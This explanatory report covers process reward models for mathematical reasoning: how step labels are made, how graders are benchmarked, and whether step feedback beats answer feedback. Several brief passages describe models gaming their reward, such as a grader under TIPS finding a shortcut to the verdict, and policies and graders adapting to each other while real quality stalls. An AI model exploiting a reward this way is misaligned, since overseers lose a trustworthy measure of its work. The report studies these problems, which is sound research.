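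On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets in ProcessBench, the second stage raised the share of flawed solutions in which R-PRM located the first error from 40.1% to 55.5%, but it lowered the share of flawless solutions that R-PRM accepted from 75.5% to 65.6%. Writing ten analyses per step also takes a lot of compute. A ten-step solution needs 100 analyses, while an ordinary PRM needs one pass.

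### Labels from people

Checking a whole solution line by line takes time, so the human labelling schemes ask only for the first error. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a grade-school mathematics problem, a reference solution and a solution from the policy. The annotators marked the first step with a *major mistake*. A step counts as one if it contains incorrect information or if the policy could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing it, so even a true statement can be a major mistake.

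A program used this one mark to label every step before the mistake as correct and every step from the mistake onwards as incorrect. The PRM therefore learned to predict whether all the steps so far are correct, so a low score at step 6 may be due to an error at step 2. Zhang and colleagues instead followed Lightman and colleagues and gave the PRM no labels after the first error.

Uesato and colleagues had a small budget and collected labels only for problems where the policy's most common answer was wrong. They dropped about 20% of the data because annotators often disagreed with others or the problem was ambiguous. This left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. The set was so small that they started the PRM from the weights of their outcome reward model (ORM) instead of training it separately.

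That ORM also made a prediction after every step. Each step's label was whether the complete solution reached the right answer, so the ORM was learning a value. Yet its predictions agreed more closely with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that the effect may be specific to their dataset, but it was an early sign that a grader can learn something about steps from outcomes alone.

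PRM800K, the dataset of Lightman and colleagues, is about 80 times larger. It covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The labellers knew the right final answer but had no reference solution, because a reference might have biased them towards one route. They chose among three labels:

- **Positive:** the step is correct, reasonable, easy to verify and moves towards the solution.
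- **Neutral:** the step meets the same standard but does not advance the solution.
- **Negative:** anything else.

Human labellers distinguish positive steps from neutral ones by judging whether the step makes progress. But Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when they calculated scores, so the distinction did not affect which solution was chosen. Counting neutral steps as negative changed the results by less than a percentage point. Wang and colleagues also found little difference between training with two classes and with three.

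Lightman and colleagues first had labellers build each solution by choosing among alternative next steps. Many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that sounded reasonable but made little progress. The researchers then had labellers work through complete solutions, labelling each step and stopping at the first negative one. This second phase produced about 95% of the labels.

A PRM learns little from obvious errors, so *Let's Verify Step by Step* used its current PRM to find solutions for labelling that scored highly but had the wrong answer. Each must therefore have contained at least one error that the PRM had missed. The PRM was retrained after each of ten rounds, and the search was repeated. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in PRM800K are correct, though 73.1% of the steps are. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM replaced the human labellers, selecting solutions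 this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as selecting them at random.

Labellers first had to pass a 30-question test by agreeing with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers used further test questions during the project to identify people whose work had got worse. Even so, the 75% threshold suggests that the labels contain some errors.

### Labels from continuations

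Wang and colleagues replaced the labellers with *Monte Carlo estimation*, a way of estimating a probability by repeated sampling. A language model continues the solution from the end of step t several times, and a program checks each final answer. The result is

c_t = continuations from step t that reach the right answer / all continuations from step t

The *soft label* is c_t. The *hard label* is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions without any human step labels, using eight continuations per step from a 7-billion-parameter model. The method still needs the correct final answer to every problem.

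Both labels are based on value, so they can give credit to a wrong step. In the egg problem, if 2 of 8 continuations from the incorrect step "3 × 12 = 38" reach the right answer of 32, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is "correct". A continuation can recover by fixing the mistake or by making another that cancels it.

Sampling more continuations doesn't solve the problem for hard labels. If the policy recovers from a false step with probability p, the chance that N continuations produce the label "correct" is

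1 − (1 − p)^N

If the policy reaches the correct answer 25% of the time after a false step, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds and the step is labeled "correct" is 68% with four continuations, 90% with eight and 99% with sixteen. The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the policy succeeds only 10% of the time even after a correct step, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time, and the step will be labeled "incorrect". Using more continuations makes this error less likely but makes it more likely that a false step is labeled "correct".

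Wang and colleagues checked 160 steps from grade-school problems by hand. With four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter model, the hard labels were right 86% of the time. With more continuations, the hard labels became less accurate, which they attribute to false steps being labeled "correct", while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human ones. Larger models wrote continuations that gave better labels, and a model whose training data had excluded the test questions gave noticeably worse ones.

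Sampling at every step is slow. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, sped it up by searching only for the first error, using a *binary search*:

1. Take a solution with a wrong final answer and sample continuations from its midpoint.
2. If any continuation succeeds, assume that the first half is correct and look for the error in the second half. If all fail, look in the first half.
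3. Split the chosen half again, and repeat until only one step is left.

In one example, a quarter of the continuations succeed after step 4, half succeed after step 6 and none succeed after step 7, so step 7 is the first error. With M steps and k continuations at each step tested, a binary search needs roughly k log₂ M continuations, while testing every step needs kM. For 16 steps and eight continuations per step, that is 32 instead of 128.

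Luo and colleagues saved further work by keeping the continuations. Each one is a new solution, and if its answer is wrong, the program can search it for an error too. To decide which solution to search next, the program uses a score that is higher when the solution starts from a promising point and is short:

Q = 0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(length / 500)

Here c is the success rate at the starting point and the length is in tokens. A wrong solution of 500 tokens gets 0.76 if c is 0.75 and 0.54 if c is 0.25. Favouring high success rates serves an aim similar to that of Lightman and colleagues, since a failure from a promising position is likely to contain an instructive mistake. A second term favours starting points that the program has rarely visited. For the same amount of computing, this method produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from sampling at every step. Luo and colleagues trained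 on 1.5 million of the 15 million.

They also cut solutions differently, using a program to split each one into roughly 16 pieces without regard to line breaks or sentence boundaries. A PRM trained on the resulting labels was still useful, so steps may not need to be meaningful units.

The binary search assumes that the policy never recovers from an error, but in the egg example it does. If two continuations from "38" succeed, the search moves on to later steps and labels the false step as correct. To limit such mistakes, Luo and colleagues removed questions that were very easy or very hard for the policy.

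Researchers disagree about whether soft or hard labels are better. Luo and colleagues found that a PRM trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference. Zhang and colleagues also found little difference until they filtered out unreliable examples, after which hard labels did much better. They argue that a soft label below 1 for a perfectly correct step blurs the line between good and bad steps. They also tested stricter hard labels, which required more than one of the eight continuations to succeed, and performance fell as the threshold rose. These experiments used different data, models and tests, so they don't establish a general rule.

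### Labels from a judge

A prompted language model can also label steps by reading the solution and judging whether each step is correct, as a human labeller would. This requires no continuations, and the label refers to the step itself rather than to what might happen later. However, the model may overlook errors or report errors that aren't there.

Zhang and colleagues compared label sources by training 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different data. They built one set of 860,000 samples and labelled it twice, once by Monte Carlo estimation with eight continuations per step and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They also trained PRMs on the public Math-Shepherd data and on PRM800K.

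| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, new data | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| Judge, new data | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The comparison between 40.1 and 46.5 is the cleanest because only the labels changed. The human-labelled set contains different problems and solutions, so its lead may not be due to the labels alone. Still, it gave the best results with less than a third of the data, including on the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, even though all its problems come from MATH.

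Monte Carlo labels gave better results on easy problems and judge labels on hard ones, a difference the averages don't show. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels for the new data scored 74.0, compared with 60.9 for the one trained on judge labels. On the harder Omni-MATH problems, the scores were 19.8 and 36.1. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels accepted 91.2% of flawless solutions on GSM8K but only 54.4% on Omni-MATH. This drop would be expected if many correct steps in difficult solutions had been labeled incorrect because no continuation reached the answer.

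In best-of-8 selection, which is scored only on final answers, the order was almost reversed. The PRM trained on the new Monte Carlo labels came first with 65.9%, and the one trained on human labels scored 64.9%. Labels that measure value are suited to picking right answers, even if they are worse for finding errors.

When the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded the solutions directly, it scored 61.2 on ProcessBench, almost 15 points more than the PRM trained with its labels. The judge's own ability was therefore not the main limit on the PRM. The PRM, which is a tenth of the judge's size and was trained to score steps without writing anything, evidently did not learn all of the judge's skill.

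Zhang and colleagues then combined the methods in a *consensus filter*. They kept a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and the judge agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on that 40% performed about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels. The filter reduces the amount of training data but not the amount of labelling, because both methods first have to label every solution.

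The filter plausibly works because the methods fail for different reasons. Monte Carlo labels go wrong when the policy recovers from errors or cannot finish a hard problem, while a judge goes wrong when it misreads a step, so the two will seldom agree on the same wrong location. But the filter discards some useful examples. In the egg problem, a good judge would mark "3 × 12 = 38" as the first error in Solution A. The hard labels would show no error, because two continuations recovered and the solution ends in 32. The filter would drop the solution, even though a PRM could learn from it how to spot bad reasoning behind a right answer.

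Zhang and colleagues trained the PRMs they released on a larger dataset filtered in this way. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, and the 72-billion-parameter model averaged 78.3.

### Training without step labels

Two methods from 2026 need no step labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, published in May, describes one that also needs no final answers. Its training signal comes from the probabilities that an ordinary language model assigns to marks of correctness.

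For each possible position of the first error, a program writes out the solution with a plus sign after every step before that position and a minus sign after the step at that position. A further version, with only plus signs, represents a solution without errors. The program then adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the language model gives to these marks:

S(j) = log P(minus after step j) + Σ log P(plus after step t), for every t before j

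Solution B multiplies correctly and then subtracts wrongly. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a plus sign after step 1 and 0.7 to a minus sign after step 2, the probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.1, the probability that it is at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and the probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The most probable outcome is an error at step 2, which is correct.

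Scoring one solution at a time like this is already a form of LLM judging. The new method scores several solutions together by placing them one after another in the same prompt, with their proposed marks, so that earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. If a proposed set of marks is consistent, each mark should make the others more plausible. However, the score can be misleadingly high when every solution has its error marked at the same position, so the method corrects for this.

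The PRM learns by reinforcement learning. It proposes error positions for a group of solutions, the language model (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct) scores the proposals jointly, and training makes high-scoring proposals more likely. An additional term in the training objective keeps the PRM from converging too early on one guess. The PRM starts as a copy of the language model with a small set of trainable weights. Training uses solutions from PRM800K without their labels. After training, the PRM scores each solution separately, without the added computation of joint scoring.

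| ProcessBench problem set | Same model, one solution at a time | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The average gain is about 11 points. The unsupervised PRM's average of 48 is close to the 46.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained with judge labels and below the 56.5 they obtained with human labels, although their PRMs started from a smaller model specialised in mathematics. In best-of-8 selection, the unsupervised PRM scored 60.1% and nine supervised PRMs scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, so this test barely distinguishes them. As a reward for training a policy, the unsupervised PRM was harder to exploit than one trained on the human labels.

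The method can only draw out knowledge the language model already has. If the model consistently rates a false argument as valid, scoring many solutions together will not reveal the mistake and may make the PRM more confident in it.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, describes a method called TIPS that trains a grader using final answers but no step labels. The grader reads a complete solution, writes out its reasoning, then gives a label for each step and a verdict on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the step labels. GRPO then reinforces everything the grader wrote in its successful attempts, including the reasoning and the step labels.

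The idea is that careful checking of steps helps the grader reach the right verdict, so rewarding the verdict also rewards the checking. The paper supports this with a lower bound on how much information the written reasoning must contain about the correctness of the steps:

information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

D is whether the solution is right, R is what the model has computed before it starts writing, and Y is the set of true step labels. H(D | R) is the uncertainty about D before the reasoning is written, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty that remains when the true step labels are also given. P_e is the grader's error rate, and H_b converts it into bits.

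Suppose the two possible verdicts are equally likely at the start (one bit of uncertainty), the grader ends up wrong 10% of the time, and the step labels fully determine the verdict. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0 = 0.53 bits about the steps. But knowing only that the solution has an error somewhere would satisfy this bound. The bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the grader can locate the error, so support for TIPS has to come from its experiments.

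Training on just 3,200 solutions raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2, the score mentioned in the first section. The version without extended thinking rose from 63.8 to 77.7. Two earlier methods that derive step scores from outcome labels, without written reasoning, reached only 28.6 and 26.7 with the same amount of data, and 45.3 and 41.5 with 197,000 solutions.

A further test confirms that writing out the reasoning matters. The first pass through the training data raised the ProcessBench score of the grader without extended thinking by 13.9 points when it could write out its reasoning before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it had to output the labels immediately. Without the reasoning, its attempts at grading a given solution were nearly identical, which left GRPO with almost no differences to compare.

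When trained with TIPS, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved at judging whole solutions, but its ability to find the first error peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had found a shortcut to the verdict. A version of the same model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both and then levelled off. The paper recommends stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the grader's responses start to get shorter, which can be detected without step labels.

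Solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning are another problem. If the outcome label comes from an answer check, Solution A is labeled correct, so a grader that finds both arithmetic errors and rejects the solution gets no reward, while one that misses them gets full reward. Careful checking can still earn more reward on average, because most flawed solutions end in a wrong answer.

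The link between steps and outcome is weaker outside mathematics. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or collected too little evidence, even if no step it took was clearly wrong. On AgentProcessBench, which tests whether a grader can find the first mistake in an AI agent's work, TIPS raised the average accuracy of three models by 2.5 to 5.4 points.

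## How is a grader itself tested?

A policy trained with a grader learns from wrong verdicts as readily as from correct ones, so developers test graders before relying on them. One kind of test compares the grader's verdicts on whole answers with human judgments or known correct answers. The other checks whether the grader can find the first wrong step in a solution.

### Verdicts on whole answers

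*RewardBench* (2024) tests graders on chat, reasoning and safety. Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. A grader passes an item if it prefers the better answer, so guessing scores 50%. But it can pass for poor reasons, such as favouring longer or more heavily formatted answers.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests for this weakness. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each prompt has three correct answers and three incorrect ones. Each set contains a concise answer, a detailed answer in plain text and a detailed answer with formatting. Comparing every correct answer with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons. The correct answer has the simpler style in the three "hard" comparisons, so a grader that judged only by style would get these wrong and the three "easy" ones right. In 2024, even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat guessing when style favoured the wrong answer.

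*Patterning in Practice* (2026) breaks down the test's 1,327 prompts by subject. For 529 mathematics and 228 coding prompts, known answers or unit tests establish which responses are correct. For 129 chat prompts, the incorrect responses contain factual errors that the benchmark's creators added. The other 441 prompts concern safety. Of these, 284 should be refused and 157 only sound dangerous, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

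*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users, and the grader usually has to pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. A grader's score can vary greatly from test to test. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a trained reward model, scored 75.8 on RewardBench 2, while *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 93.8 on RewardBench and 67.3 on RM-Bench for the same model.

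A high score also predicts success in some uses better than in others. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection, the results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. They then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, and some top scorers gave poor results because they came from a different base model than the policy. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model for training, but a high one doesn't guarantee that it will work.

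Written solutions to competition problems can earn partial marks, so a judge has to match human marks, not just pick the better solution. *Rethinking LLM Judges*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, tested five models on two sets of human-graded solutions, Putnam-AXIOM-Grading and IMO-GradingBench. The paper found that letting the judge reason freely before marking often made its marks less consistent and had no significant effect on performance. Reasoning within a prescribed structure often improved agreement with the human marks, especially for models built for reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1.

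More elaborate procedures, including G-Eval and debates between models, did worse than simpler ones. Comparing the solution with a reference answer in a single pass was the most reliable method, ranking in the top three for all five models and first for three. This supports the earlier evidence that much of a judge's accuracy comes from the reference.

### Finding the first wrong step

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions that twelve open models wrote for problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Three people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise looked for the first wrong step in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the team kept the solution only if three people agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions, so the test may leave out some of the hardest cases.

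A prompted judge can name the first wrong step directly, but a PRM gives only step scores, so a program has to derive the first wrong step from them. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the first error and accepts the solution if no step scores below 0.5.

ProcessBench then combines two accuracies. One, a, is the share of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the exact first error. The other, b, is the share of flawless solutions that it accepts. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean:

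F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The PRM that Zhang and colleagues at Qwen trained on the Math-Shepherd data located 4.0% of first errors on Omni-MATH and accepted 95.0% of flawless solutions. Its F1, the harmonic mean of these two rates, is 2 × 4.0 × 95.0 / 99.0, or 7.7. The ordinary average would be 49.5, even though this PRM accepts nearly everything. A grader that accepted every solution would have an F1 of 0. The overall ProcessBench score is the average F1 across the four problem sets.

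Requiring a grader to locate an error exactly is a demanding standard. *OPV* (2025) reports that most models trained for long reasoning score above 90% on ProcessBench if they only have to detect that a solution contains an error. *OPV* attributes this to the older models that wrote the solutions, which tend to make elementary mistakes. ProcessBench also contains no proof problems, because every problem has a final answer that a program can check.

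*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether graders can detect a wider range of faults. GPT-4o rewrote correct solutions from PRM800K to contain one of eight kinds of fault, such as a contradiction between steps, a missing condition or circular reasoning. A ninth category contains alternative correct solutions, which the grader should accept. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved over 92% of the changes.

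An average PRMBench solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are faulty, so a grader that approved every step would be right about 84% of steps. The PRMBench score therefore combines separate F1 scores for correct and faulty steps. F1 has its more common meaning here, so for faulty steps it is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged steps that are faulty and the share of faulty steps that the grader flags. Many PRMs tend to approve steps. ReasonEval-7B recognised 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of faulty ones.

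People scored 83.8 on PRMBench, and the best models in the original comparison scored 68.8. Part of the gap exists because the test counts redundant and circular steps as faults. Open PRMs averaged 51.7 on these two categories, compared with 60.0 on false or inconsistent steps. Training a PRM only on correctness does not teach it to reject true statements that add nothing.

### Why best-of-N can mislead

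Before these tests existed, researchers mostly evaluated PRMs by best-of-N selection, which needs no step labels. But this method checks only the final answer, which can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. In ProcessBench, annotators found errors in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that had the right answer, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH.

Best-of-N can therefore penalise a PRM for scoring steps correctly. In the egg problem, Solution A has the right answer and Solution B does not, but correct step scores multiply to 0 for both, so a program choosing between them picks A only half the time. A grader that checked only the answer would pick A every time.

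Zhang and colleagues compared several graders on both kinds of test. For best-of-8, a 7-billion-parameter policy model wrote the solutions to problems from seven test sets. ProcessBench includes 259 Omni-MATH solutions with the right answer but flawed working, and the last column gives the share of these in which the PRM found the error.

| Grader | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench | Errors found behind right answers |
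|---|---|---|---|
| 7B PRM, Math-Shepherd data | 64.3 | 28.9 | 1.2% |
| 7B PRM, PRM800K | 64.9 | 56.5 | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 67.6 | 73.5 | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 69.3 | 78.3 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (an ORM) | 68.9 | 38.9 | not reported |

The first two PRMs differ by only 0.6 points in best-of-8, although one finds more than twenty times as many of the hidden errors. The two largest graders score almost the same in best-of-8, but the PRM scores twice as high as the ORM on ProcessBench. Best-of-8 leaves little room to separate graders, because choosing the most common answer scored 66.2 and a perfect selector would have scored 74.7.

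Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step received the lowest score. When a program multiplies the step scores or takes their minimum, the lowest-scoring step largely decides whether the program selects the solution. For four open PRMs (two versions of EurusPRM, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. The figure was much lower for the two Qwen PRMs. The final step usually states the answer, so the four open PRMs were working much like ORMs. Most first errors in ProcessBench come early in the solution, although a mistake can occur in the last step.

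Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch using seven PRMs. PRMBench scores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5, while best-of-8 scores on two mathematics sets stayed between 72.7 and 75.1. The rank correlation between the two was −0.05, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. Seven PRMs are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the Qwen results show that a PRM can do well on both tests. A good best-of-N score is weak evidence that a PRM can check reasoning, but best-of-N is still the right test for a developer who only wants to select correct answers.

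### A correct verdict from a poor assessment

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. It can pick the better of two answers because that answer is longer, then write criteria and comparisons that justify the choice. Tests like RewardBench would count this as a success.

Chen and colleagues measured the two things separately. Their grader, STEP-GRM, reads two answers, writes a rubric, decides which answer is better on each criterion (or declares a tie), and then gives an overall preference. They tested it on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences, using three measures:

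- **Outcome accuracy:** how often the overall preference matches the human one.
- **Process consistency:** how closely the grader's criteria match those in the human feedback.
- **Local accuracy:** how often the verdicts on the matching criteria are correct.

| Training | Outcome accuracy | Process consistency | Local accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a larger model's evaluations | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
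| Then reinforcement learning on the overall preference alone | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| Then full STEP-GRM training | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Training that rewarded only the overall preference made the grader's overall verdicts more accurate but the assessments behind them worse. STEP-GRM adds two training signals. A reference rubric guides the choice of criteria, and a separate model checks the grader's judgment on each criterion. That model is given only the two answers and the criterion, not the overall preference, so its check doesn't reward the grader for making every judgment match that preference. Compared with training on the preference alone, STEP-GRM raised local accuracy, which covers the judgments on individual criteria, by 11.5 points but outcome accuracy by only 1.8. A test of overall verdicts alone would have missed most of the improvement.

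These results seem to conflict with those of TIPS, the method from the previous section that rewarded only the final verdict and greatly improved a grader's ability to find errors. The different tasks may explain this. In mathematics, checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. But superficial features such as length can predict which of two chat answers people prefer, so a grader can earn the reward without checking anything. Even with TIPS, one model's verdicts kept improving after its ability to find errors had begun to decline.

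### When a judge tests its own work

A test is circular when the same judge supplies both the training reward and the final evaluation. Suppose training improves a policy's answers by 3 points but also makes them longer, and the judge adds 4 points for the extra length. The measured gain will be 7 points, and repeating the test on new questions won't reveal the problem. With a second judge that adds 2 points for the extra length, the measured gain would be 5. Changing the judge therefore helps only to the extent that the two judges have different biases.

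*Rubrics as Rewards* measured its HealthBench gains with a circular test of this kind, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that policies and graders can adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stagnates or falls. They recommend evaluating the policy and its feedback separately.

Tests of graders can also be circular, because a language model often supplies the correct labels:

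- In RewardBench 2, two LLM judges decided which answers to the 475 factuality prompts were accurate, and the team kept only answers on which they agreed. It spot-checked the results, but a grader with the same blind spots could still get credit for a wrong verdict.
- *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) had no human step labels, so it tested its step grader against labels from GPT-5-mini.
- *LegalRewardBench* (2026) points out that an earlier test of legal reward models relied solely on LLM judges for its labels.

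STEP-GRM's evaluation has a milder form of this problem. Qwen3.5-Plus turned the human feedback into reference evaluations and calculated process consistency and local accuracy. Another Qwen3.5 model wrote the evaluations that STEP-GRM first learned to imitate, so some of the improvement may reflect a shared style. Style can't explain why a grader with the same imitation training got worse on both measures when it was then trained on the overall preference alone.

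### Current scores

These are the best results in recent comparisons:

| Test | Best score | Grader | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 85.0 | Skill-RM, a judge based on Qwen3.5-27B | June 2026 |
| RM-Bench | 92.8 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a trained reward model | June 2026 |
| ProcessBench | 87.9 | o1-mini, a prompted judge | December 2024 |
| PRMBench | 74.6 | GPRM-14B, a PRM that writes out its analysis | November 2026 |

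The first two scores come from *Skill-RM* (2026). A score of 92.8 on RM-Bench means the reward model got at least 78% of the hard comparisons right, even if it got all the others right. Style bias is therefore much less of a problem for the best reward models than it was in 2024. Rubrics don't always help on these tests. In *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a small judge, Rubric-RM-4B, scored 56.5 on RewardBench 2 without a rubric and 51.3 with one it had written itself.

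The PRMBench result comes from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026). Its PRM takes as input its own verdicts on the earlier steps and, unlike an ordinary PRM, the later steps too. In the paper's analysis, adding the later steps cut the share of cases in which the grader misplaced the first error from 37.6% to 15.7%. Both step-level tests use finished solutions, so the later steps are available. A program that searches for a solution one step at a time would first have to generate them, which takes extra computation.

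GPRM-14B scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, below the 85.2 that TIPS reached in September 2026 with a 4-billion-parameter model. Errors are harder to find in the work of AI agents that use tools. In *AgentProcessBench* (March 2026), GPT-5.2-Chat labelled 74.8% of steps correctly but found the first error in 61.1% of cases.

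## Does feedback on steps give better models than feedback on the final answer?

A grader that is good at finding errors doesn't necessarily produce a better policy. A better policy might reach the right answer more often, or it might reach it through sound reasoning more often. Two early experiments comparing step feedback with answer feedback seemed to disagree, partly because they measured different things.

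### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first comparison in 2022, using a 70-billion-parameter model and the GSM8K word problems. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of the 1,319 test problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, which is the share of correctly answered problems with a mistake in the working. To estimate trace error, annotators checked the working for 200 correctly answered problems per model.

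In this experiment, "process-based" methods included more than PRMs. The simplest was *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trained the model to imitate step-by-step solutions written by people. The simplest outcome-based method started with the base model and five worked examples in its prompt. The model attempted each training problem 96 times, a program kept the attempts with the right final answer, and the model trained on those before trying again.

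Other versions replaced the answer check with a reward model. With an ORM, the model trained on the highest-scoring of 96 solutions. With a PRM, a program sampled 96 candidates for each step, kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there. At test time, every model generated 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| Training | Selection at test time | Trace error | Final-answer error |
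|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| SFT | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Answer check | ORM | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| ORM reward | ORM | 5.5% | 13.8% |
| SFT | ORM | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| SFT | PRM | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| SFT, then answer check | ORM | 3.7% | 14.2% |
| SFT, then ORM reward | ORM | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| SFT, then PRM reward | PRM | 3.8% | 12.9% |

Training on answers alone gave a final-answer error of 23.5%, almost the same as the 22.3% from imitating human solutions, and it needed only one to four tokens of human-written text per problem instead of hundreds. But it gave worse reasoning. In one solution, the model correctly doubled a man's daily use of six face masks to get 12 for two days, but explained this by writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

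Uesato and colleagues report a trace error of 12.4% for the best model trained directly on answers and 3.8% for their best process-based method. However, the 12.4% model had seen only the five human solutions in its prompt. The model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on answers had a trace error of 3.7%, so much of the gap seems to come from the starting point, not the reward. The estimates also depend heavily on how one counts disagreements between annotators. The 12.4% could be anywhere from 2.1% to 22.8%, and the 3.8% from 0.5% to 7.1%.

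Replacing the answer check with an ORM reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the ORM had learned only from final answers. The ORM's predictions matched the human labels on 85% of steps, compared with 77% for the labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to recognise a correct step than to work out the final answer internally and compare. They expect this approach to work less well outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can help to produce a highly rated result.

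The experiment gives no evidence that a PRM reward trains a better policy than an ORM reward. Final-answer error was 12.9% with the PRM and 12.7% with the ORM. When each policy wrote a single solution without selection, the PRM-trained policy did worse (34.4% error compared with 31.2%). The PRM had little training data, though.

Better reasoning did have the practical benefit of reducing final-answer error further when the model could decline problems. When the SFT model declined the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident, its error fell about fivefold with the PRM, from 14.1% to 2.7%. The same rule reduced the error only threefold for the model trained on answers alone.

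### Competition problems

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared a PRM and an ORM, both based on GPT-4, on 500 harder problems from MATH. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems. The ORM did only slightly better than a majority vote, although it was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the PRM. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased.

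The same pattern appeared on 234 questions from recent US exams, which were too new to be in the models' training data. Here each grader chose from 100 solutions.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
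| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome reward model did worse than a majority vote on all three AP exams. The process reward model did best on every exam, including chemistry and physics, even though its step labels came only from mathematics.

These comparisons are not controlled, because the two graders learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment with models that had used about 200 times less compute in pretraining. The large PRM took the place of the human labellers, so the team could label the same solutions in three ways:

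- **Answer check:** a program marks the whole solution right or wrong by its final answer.
- **Whole-solution verdict:** the large PRM marks the whole solution right or wrong.
- **Step labels:** the large PRM marks each step up to the first error.

Graders trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. Graders trained on whole-solution verdicts came second, and those trained on answer checks came last. This ranking reflects two benefits of process supervision. Whole-solution verdicts work better than answer checks because they give less credit to right answers reached through bad reasoning. Step labels work better still because they also show where the first error is.

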